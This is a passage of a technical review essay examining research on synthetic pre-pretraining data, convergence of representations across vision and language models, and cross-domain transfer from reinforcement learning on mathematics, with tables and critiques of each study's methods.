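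5. They cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells. A block can have 10,000 different colourings, and each colouring became one token. With a start and an end marker, a grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 54 grids in order of time.

Each sequence has a new rule, so memorising old rules helps little. To predict the next block, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the latest one. In Baxter's terms, each sequence is a separate task, and the environment is the set of all the rules.

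When the text stage begins, Lee and colleagues discard the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens) and the output layer, because the vocabulary has changed. They keep the rest of the network's weights. The network therefore can't carry knowledge about particular tokens into the text stage.

### The gains that started the debate

Researchers often report these gains in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on brackets and then on 1.6 billion tokens of text. Stern and colleagues report that the final loss was about 0.6% lower than without the brackets, which makes perplexity about 2% lower. Hu and colleagues also reported that the model reached the same loss as an ordinary one with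 33% fewer tokens, and that it was better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They attributed this to grammar-like structure the model learned from the brackets.

Lee and colleagues reported larger effects from just 164 million tokens of automata. In most of their tests, on models of 400 million to 3 billion weights, perplexity on web text, mathematics and code fell by about 4–6%. The largest drop was 8.6%, for the 400-million-weight model. On educational web pages, perplexity fell by 4% for a model of 1.6 billion weights and 6% for one of 3 billion. The larger of these two models also reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.6 times as fast.

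Scores on reasoning tests rose too, though unevenly. The share of school mathematics problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning puzzles with four attempts each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. On a programming test, the difference was not statistically significant.

Most surprisingly, they found that training first on automata worked better than training first on text. One model started with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, about ten times as many tokens as the automata, and was allowed to keep its embeddings. The model that started on automata still had 5% lower perplexity.

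Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. Code benefited most from training on automata with simpler rules, while mathematics and web text benefited most from those with more complex rules. We would expect this difference if the benefit depended on how closely the structure of the automata matched that of the text.

### A gain that depended on the starting weights

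Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with a model of 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web text. The automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment, perhaps because the original description omitted some details of the model.

Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02, the value already used for most other weights. The table sets the perplexity of the original model without automata to 100.

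| Starting embeddings | Text only | Automata, then text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Standard deviation 0.02 | 91.0 | About 91 |

The new starting point improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and left no measurable difference between the two methods. The automata may therefore have been compensating for a poor starting point. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of automata data with the new starting point, so this experiment alone does not rule out that automata data could help a well-initialized model.

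Stern and colleagues' broader tests come closer to showing that. In one set, they added the artificial stage to a fixed amount of text and chose the best of three kinds of starting weights for every method. Brackets and automata each lowered the loss of a 336-million-weight model when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. At a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared with the best starting weights but remained with the other two kinds, so a researcher who tried only one of those two would have concluded that the artificial stage still worked.

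In the other tests, total computation was fixed, so training on artificial data left less computation for training on text. The table shows the loss on unseen web pages, in bits per byte, when the first stage uses 5% of the total. The three columns are for totals of 1, 3 and 9 billion billion arithmetic operations.

| First stage | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.873 |
| Other web text | 0.980 | 0.924 | 0.874 |
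| Brackets | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.876 |
| Automata | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

The artificial data raised the loss by about 0.3% to 0.4% at each budget. For comparison, the first row shows how quickly loss falls as the budget grows, and at that rate, discarding 5% of the computation would raise the loss by a little under 0.3%. So for predicting text, training these models on brackets or automata was about as useful as leaving that computation unused.

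The largest run had a similar result. Stern and colleagues trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, far more than a model that size strictly needed. Replacing the first half billion tokens with artificial data generated from brackets or automata did not improve the loss or the average score on 22 benchmarks.

### Better benchmark scores in larger models

A month earlier, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, But Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on four collections of text, with and without first training them on brackets. The bracket stage used about 1 billion tokens and the text stage about 21 billion. They then compared average scores on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense.

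The brackets raised the average by 0.8 points in the smallest models, 1.4 in the middle ones and 1.3 in the largest. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model size and text collection improved at least slightly. Those that improved little or not at all mostly used OLMo3, which contains many academic papers. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain this pattern.

Most of these comparisons were run only once, but one with 3-billion-weight models was repeated from three random starting points and showed gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. After 100 billion tokens, models of that size were still ahead by 1.2 points on one collection and 1.6 on another. In one comparison, the model that had started on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. A 7-billion-weight model gained an average of 0.6 points over a longer run.

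Hu and colleagues had attributed the benefit to grammar, so Yamaguchi and colleagues tested grammar separately. They found no consistent improvement on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. The gain was larger than the variation during training in only one of the 12 combinations, compared with 10 of 12 for the general benchmarks. Stern and colleagues' BLiMP scores were mostly flat too, so training on brackets did not reliably improve grammar in either study.

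Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the brackets teach long-range retrieval, the ability to find a particular earlier item and use it. They measured this ability with passages that repeat a list of nouns, so a model can predict the second list by looking back at the first. Average loss on these passages fell in all 12 combinations. The general benchmarks that improved most consistently also had answers that depend on an earlier passage.

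Other artificial tasks gave further support. Training on automata, whose next state depends on the matching part of the previous grid, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points. Training on a task called Set, where the model copies a list without its duplicates, lowered it by 7.2. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set requires tracking only which symbols have appeared, not where. But scores after Set swung by several points during training, so this first stage may simply have left the weights in a bad state.

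The retrieval explanation fits what Lee and colleagues found about attention layers, and I think it is more plausible than the grammar explanation. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gains. In one of the three repeated runs, the retrieval measure got slightly worse, yet the benchmark gain was still 1.9 points. Training first on ordinary text improved retrieval more than brackets did in any combination, but benchmark scores hardly changed. If better retrieval were the main cause of better scores, the two should be more closely correlated.

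### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies used brackets and automata, but they differ in several other ways.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 500 million to 7 billion weights | 179 million to 881 million weights |
| Main measure | Average of ten benchmarks | Loss on unseen text |
| Computation | Artificial stage adds about 5% | Artificial stage mostly replaces text |
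| Starting weights | One method | Three methods in some tests |
| Training settings | The same with and without brackets | Mostly tuned for each method |

The extra computation explains only a small part of the disagreement. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' longer runs, doubling the text from 21 to 42 billion tokens raised the ordinary 3-billion-weight models' scores by about 3.6 points. At that rate, 5% more text would add about a quarter of a point, while the brackets added more than a point. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained control models whose first stage was ordinary text of the same length as the bracket stage. These stayed within half a point of the models with no first stage, and the bracket models beat them by about one point on average.

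That control may be flawed because its training restarted between the two stages, with a fresh learning-rate schedule and a cleared optimizer. A restart makes sense after brackets, because the data change completely, but it interrupts text training that could have continued. Stern and colleagues found that clearing the optimizer made the text control worse. When they trained without a break, a first stage of other web text gave practically the same loss as the baseline. Lee and colleagues also restarted training in their text comparison, which may help explain why automata seemed better than text. But a weak control can't explain Yamaguchi and colleagues' whole result, because the bracket models also beat models trained without interruption.

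The difference in measures could matter more. Loss is averaged over every token, and a model can predict most tokens from the last few words. If training on brackets helps only with the few tokens that depend on something much earlier, it could raise scores on tests that target those tokens while barely changing the loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim an improvement in loss, so the two sets of results are compatible on this point.

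However, Stern and colleagues also ran benchmarks, including two of those on which Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the clearest gains. Averaged over three runs, Stern and colleagues' largest models scored 26.3 without an artificial stage, 26.4 with automata and 26.2 with brackets. Individual runs typically differed by almost a point, so with only three runs, the true difference could be as much as two points in either direction. A gain as large as the one Yamaguchi and colleagues report could easily have gone unnoticed, so this result is weak evidence against it.

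The benchmark gains might still depend on how the starting weights were set. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single method throughout, and Stern and colleagues have shown that a better one can erase a gain of several per cent. Neither study compared starting methods in models of 3 billion weights or more, where the best evidence for brackets comes from. On present evidence, artificial data do not seem to reduce the average loss of a well-tuned model with plenty of text, and a benchmark gain of about one point seems real but not yet explained.

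The studies also suggest different answers about what survives the text stage. When Stern and colleagues switched their models from artificial data to text, performance on the artificial data immediately got worse. The models may still have kept something useful, since a model could forget brackets but still look back at earlier text. Stern and colleagues reply that the same thing happened when the first stage was computer code, which contains many ordinary words that the text stage continues to train. Mixing the artificial data into every batch, instead of putting it all first, prevented the forgetting but did not clearly improve text prediction, so forgetting can't be the only reason the benefit is small.

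### Music, proteins and random numbers

In a third study, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on one of several sources, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. The sources were piano music, protein sequences, artificial grammars based on English sentence structure, and cellular automata that run along a line instead of a grid. As a control, they also used random numbers.

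Music, the grammars and the simpler automata reduced loss the most. With the best of them, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens, including those from the first stage, to match one trained on language alone. Two of the grammars differed only in word frequencies. One had a few very common words and mostly rare ones, as real languages do, while the other used all words equally often. Both helped equally, so matching the word frequencies of real languages seems to make little difference.

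Protein sequences helped less, even though they encode a lot about how molecules fold and function. The models' weights barely changed during training on these sequences, so the models probably learned little of that structure. The concept of epiplexity is based on this distinction between the structure in data and the structure that a particular learner can extract.

Random numbers contain no pattern that could carry over to language, yet training on them helped about as much as training on proteins. This part of the benefit must therefore come from something else, such as weights of a more convenient size. Stern and colleagues' result with the embeddings supports this explanation. If a study compares artificial data only with an untrained network, its results may appear to show a benefit from structure when almost any training would have produced the same improvement. Music and grammars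 did clearly better than random numbers, so structure itself may also provide some benefit.

However, none of the non-language sources reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Only a first stage of training on English Wikipedia did, raising scores by about 1.2 points on tests given without further training. It also reduced the loss far more than any other source, even though only a third of the later text was English.

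Artificial data might still be useful for a language that has few written records and no Wikipedia to add. Stern and colleagues' gains with 50 and 100 million tokens of text are encouraging for such cases. But when they fixed the computing budget, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens gave a lower loss than spending any of that budget on brackets or automata.

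## Do different models come to represent the world in the same way?

In experiments with artificial data, researchers look for shared structure by training a model on one source and testing it on another. They can also compare models that were trained separately. Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. If a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways, the likeliest common cause is the world that the photographs show and the text describes, because the models had no training examples in common.

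Such a result would support the stronger reading of shared structure, that knowing one domain shortens the description of another. If pictures and text both lead to the same representation of the world, a learner that has already learned it from text needs less information to make sense of pictures.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Here the shadows are images and text. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

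1. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs. Far fewer also work for judging distances, naming breeds and predicting what an animal will do next, so models that learn many tasks have fewer options.
2. If a best representation exists, a large model is more likely to be able to compute it. Two small models may each settle on a different approximation.
3. When several representations fit the data equally well, simplicity bias favours the simplest, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen as models grow.

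The third reason holds only if different networks are biased towards the same kind of simplicity. Teney and colleagues' experiments with activation functions suggest that whether they are depends on how the networks are designed.

Huh and colleagues also describe a possible endpoint. In an idealised world, every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and a model learns which events tend to occur close together. They prove that, under mild conditions, the similarity such a model assigns to events a and b approaches, up to a constant,

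log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If gulls and beaches turn up together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on captions would both arrive at this value, because both records cover the same events.

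Real pictures and captions lose information. A photograph can't fully express a belief in free speech, for example, and a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two sources share limits how similar their representations can become. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text and images align but argues that the Platonic reading is unmotivated. It objects that representations can't converge on an event in the world, because an event is not a representation. The formula does provide a definite endpoint, but only for the idealised world.

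### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare how two models relate inputs to one another, because they can't compare the models' numbers directly. One model may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and the tenth number in one list doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. For their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the k closest pairs in each model's representation and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions.

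Here is an invented example with five items and k = 1.

| Item | Closest picture | Closest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red car on a beach | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2. Blue car in a garage | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Tabby cat on a sofa | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4. Tiger in long grass | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5. Orange sunset over a beach | 4 | 1 | No |

The vision model places the sunset nearest to the tiger because both pictures are orange, while the language model places it nearest to the car because both captions mention a beach. The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Random lists would score 0.25 on average, since each item has four possible neighbours.

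Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, checking how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

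### Scores that rise with model size

Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of items. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each of two models, CKA makes a table of how similar every item is to every other and subtracts the averages. It then scores the agreement between the two tables from 0 to 1. Researchers call CKA a global measure and the overlap of near neighbours a local one.

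Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One cause is the width of the representations. With many numbers per item and few items, even unrelated tables agree to some extent by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected CKA when pictures and captions are randomly paired:

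√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of independent ways each varies. With 1,024 items, the expected score is 0.05 if both dimensions are 50 and 0.29 if both are 300. The expected score for nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, regardless of the models' width.

The other cause is the choice of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A pair of 12-layer models gives 144 comparisons and a pair of 40-layer models gives 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

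To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They found the level c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted each real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if s was below c.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items. It lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were close to each other, but not on how close. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They consider this a refinement rather than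 a refutation of the original hypothesis.

The correction can also remove a real trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's best layer scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the order reverses. This can happen because the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the best real score comes from other layers. Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, CKA that rose with size before correction still rose after it. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

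### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a small collection, two models may match an item with the same neighbour because the collection has no better match. In the five-item example, both models matched the red car with the blue one because it was the only other car. With a million more items, the vision model might match the red car with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might match it with a caption naming the same make of car, so the neighbours would differ even though both were sensible.

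Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items. The overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original evidence shows agreement about broad categories, such as cars, but is little evidence of agreement about finer ones.

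Shi and colleagues point out that matching ten neighbours among millions is a much finer test than matching ten among a thousand, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so a finer test does not have to give a score near zero. Vision and language models therefore seem to organise the details differently.

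Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items to see whether stronger models had continued to become more like vision models. The trend levelled off when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued when they measured it by text prediction and everyday common sense. They did not improve the vision models at the same time, which could have limited the scores, although all four sizes of their main vision model gave the same result.

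Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the researchers also used captions of up to 500 words generated by Google's Gemini model. Longer captions made the vision and language models' representations more similar, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that length, similarity between vision and language models, measured by CKA, was 83–92% of the similarity between two vision models. It was only 51–58% on a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of items, but 77–85% when the ranking included only pairs from the same class, such as two pictures of one kind of object. This higher agreement within classes complicates the conclusion that the models agree on categories and disagree on details.

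### Which things are related, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues' local measure counts which items are neighbours, while their global ones depend on the size of every distance or similarity. The contrast between them could therefore come from the difference between local and global structure, or from the difference between relations and distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate the two explanations with a global measure that ignores distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees shared.

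The overlap between trees generally rose with model size, much as the overlap between neighbours did, on the same 204 pairs of models and after the same correction. The researchers then also required the distances to agree. They weighted each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ is the tolerance. The table gives the weight when the lengths differ by 10% and the average share of the original score that remained.

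| Tolerance τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter standard would lower the scores, so the more informative result is that their rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart things are.

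The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure with k = 1. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared between the models' trees. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but had no established trend with size.

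The gap between relations and distances may arise even if the models have learned the same things. If one model stretches large distances more than another, without changing their order, every item keeps the same neighbours but CKA falls. Shi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives lead to this outcome in a simplified setting with unlimited data.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on which differences between representations count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a loose enough standard can make convergence almost trivial on a limited sample, while models of different widths and objectives generally can't meet a standard that requires equal distances. The evidence best supports a modest version, in which vision and language models agree on broad groupings well above chance and more capable models agree more, at least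 up to a point.

### Shared data, shared design or a shared world?

Even this agreement might come from similarities in how the models are built and trained, rather than from the world. Most large language models train on overlapping collections of web pages, and most are transformers, so they could develop similar representations whether or not those representations are accurate.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much models' training data and tasks overlapped. In one set of experiments, they trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. In another, both models trained on the same images, each containing a coloured digit and a shape, but the similarity of their tasks varied. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn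 to name the shape, digit and colour. More shared data and more similar tasks each tended to make the models more alike, and the two together had the strongest effect. Sharing data and having to extract the same information are therefore both causes of similarity.

The evidence on whether design makes models similar is mixed. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Training can't explain the similarity between untrained models. But these scores lack Gröger and colleagues' correction for accidental agreement, which should be large when wide models are compared on only 800 items. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which instead compares the displacements between representations,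 reports almost no similarity between untrained models.

Design also matters in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained identical predictors on top of different vision networks. In most of the five environments, predictors attached to transformers became more alike during training, while the one attached to ResNet, a convolutional network, remained different. Poor planning may not fully explain this difference. ResNet's predictor was often much worse at planning, but in a maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and its representation was still the least similar to the others.

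Comparing vision models with language models avoids much of this problem, because photographs and sentences have little direct overlap as training data. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of model may reflect human interests as well as the world itself. *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that today's large models can't be trained on completely independent data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

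Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built an artificial world from the positions of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers were trained to answer geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three. They saw code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, but never the coordinates. Models trained on a single type of question had noticeably different representations. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, with a CKA similarity of about 0.85 in the middle layers, even when they shared no question type.

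This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' first argument, that few representations work for many tasks at once. All the models had the same design, so design alone can't explain why those trained on more tasks were more alike. Their training answers differed, but all came from one map. A sharper test would add a second map, with the cities in random positions but the same code numbers, questions and network. If models of the two maps were as similar as models of the same map, the similarity would have to come from something other than the world. With real data, the equivalent would be to show that models with different designs, trained on unrelated records of the same things, are more alike than models with one design trained on records of different things.

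### Similar representations and different abilities

Even if the world does cause the similarity, the models may not understand the same things, and skill may not transfer between domains. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a system enters the same state when it encounters a dog and when it encounters a horse in poor light, correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs or something broader. Two models could have matching states and make the same mistake. They argue that researchers also need to find out what a state does inside the model.

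Usama and Chang found that the average similarity (CKA) between language models' representations was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer began to take shape, but 0.274 in the later layers. Models were slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. A simple classifier trained on one model's representations predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But when the researchers removed the part of the representation that carried this information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed.

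Huh and colleagues found that language models whose representations were closer to those of a vision model scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. But stronger models tend to do better on many measures, so this correlation does not show that the similarity caused the higher scores.

A more direct test is to join parts of two models. Li, Ma and colleagues connected the predictors of separately trained world models through small adapters, training only the adapters. Several combinations could still plan well, so the original models' representations were interchangeable to some extent. However, each combination was tested only in the environment where both of its models had trained.

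Park tested whether a shared representation helps a model generalize to new cities. A model trained on all seven types of question had developed a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on one type of question about them, along with some of the original data. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other types of question, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. When the fine-tuning combined several types, some of them made it harder for the model to place the new cities on its existing map.

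## Does training a model in one domain improve it in others?

Park's transformers had trained only on questions about cities, whereas a commercial language model has trained on text about nearly every subject before anyone fine-tunes it. This broad training makes transfer easier to produce but harder to interpret. Researchers usually test for transfer by training a pretrained model further in one domain and comparing its scores in other domains before and after.

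### Two ways to learn mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first surveyed more than 20 publicly available models with extra training in reasoning. Those trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost some. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights.

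The researchers trained copies of the model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used a larger model's solutions that had reached the right answer as examples. Reinforcement learning rewarded each copy based only on its final answer. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
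| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. The copy trained with supervised fine-tuning learned nearly as much mathematics and improved at science, but it became much worse at following instructions and spotting false answers. Another copy, trained to imitate short solutions written without long reasoning, declined similarly.

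### Knowing an answer and giving it in the right form

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may be able to produce the right answer but fail to put it where the scoring program can extract it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to fix this, because an answer that the training checker can't extract earns no reward. If scores in planning or medicine then rise for this reason, the gain counts as transfer, since training on mathematics caused it, but it is poor evidence that those fields share structure with mathematics.

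In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues, using mathematics problems from the same collection. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% in Huan and colleagues' tests and from 54.3% to 66.1% in Cheng and colleagues'. The final scores are close, but the starting scores differ by more than 40 points even though the base model is the same. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on how the researchers tested the base model.

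This distorts the Transferability Index, which Huan and colleagues use to summarize transfer. The index divides a model's average percentage gain on outside tasks by its average percentage gain in mathematics. The reinforcement-learning model's rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench counts as a 511% gain, which is about 87% of its total gain on the four outside tests of reasoning. The copy that imitated short solutions became worse at programming and medical questions, yet it scored 741.5 on the index, against 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model. It had improved greatly on ACPBench but learned little mathematics, so the index divided a large gain by a small one.

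Some of the harm from supervised fine-tuning may also come from how the model formats its answers. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it usually gave no answer the scoring program could recognise.

Programming and science provide better evidence of a real gain. The two studies measured almost identical starting scores for the base model on LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (science), and both found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved them. Programming scores rose by 10.9 points in Huan and colleagues' study and 5.9 in Cheng and colleagues', while science scores rose by 15.1 and 4.9 points, respectively. On other benchmarks, the studies disagree even about whether scores rose or fell. Cheng and colleagues' model fell from 35.8% to 29.1% on HaluEval and from 66.2% to 59.6%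 on IFEval.

### The same problems in two models

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same 48,000 problems. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
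| ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| MC-TACO | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| ToolUse (calling a software tool) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |

On 8 of 14 tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, though in two of these, one model changed by half a point or less. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen was a raw base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. Gemma also learned much less mathematics. Still, the results show that training on mathematics does not always help with planning or always harm tool use.

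Individual responses show that the losses have different causes. In one ToolUse problem, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request. After training, it made the same request, then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so the scorer marked it wrong. In a HaluEval problem, the background text dated one magazine to the 1840s, and the proposed answer was that another magazine had started first. Qwen rejected this answer before training and accepted it afterwards. Both responses were in the required form, so this was a mistake of judgment.

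The choice of training problems matters too. Qwen scored 23.6% on the programming test CodeContests when Cheng and colleagues trained it on mathematics alone, and 30.2% when they added 5,000 programming problems. Its score on the mathematics test AIME 2024 was also higher with the added problems, at 46.2% instead of 33.1%. Training on programming may therefore have helped with mathematics, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

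### A shared library of strategies

To explain why the same training can help one task and hurt another, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as having two stages, in which the model picks a strategy, such as deriving a formula or checking every case, and then carries it out. All problems share the same set of strategies, and training changes how often the model picks each one.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the effect of training on the probability that the model assigns to a strategy on a new problem. For each training problem, the original probability is multiplied by the factor by which training raised or lowered the probability of the same strategy there. This factor counts for more if the model's internal features treat the two problems as similar. Rescaling then makes the probabilities of all strategies add up to 1.

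With one training problem and two strategies, the theorem reduces to a formula for odds, where the odds are the probability of one strategy divided by that of the other:

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

Here c is the overlap between the two problems. It is 1 if the model represents them identically and 0 if it treats them as unrelated, and it can be negative.

Suppose that only a derivation solves the training problem, and that the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. Training raises the share of derivations on this problem from 50% to 90%, so the odds of a derivation rise from 1 to 9. Two other tasks each have an overlap of 0.5 with this problem, and before training, the model chooses each strategy half the time on both. Training multiplies the odds of a derivation on each task by 9^0.5 = 3, so the model now tries a derivation 75% of the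 time on both.

| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a derivation | 50% | 75% |
| Needs a check of every case | 50% | 25% |

Success on one task has risen as much as success on the other has fallen, although the model has neither learned a new strategy nor forgotten an old one. If training continues until the model uses a derivation 99.99% of the time on the training problem, success on the two tasks will be about 99% and 1%. A different model might represent the problems so that the overlap is −0.5. The same training would then divide the odds by 3, so success would fall on the first task and rise on the second. In this way, identical data could push Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions.

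The proof assumes that training leaves the model's features unchanged, which is at best an approximation. A bigger weakness is that the theory can fit almost any pattern of gains and losses if nobody measures the overlaps first. Cheng and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the theory. A stricter test would be to estimate the overlaps before training and use them to predict which tasks will improve.

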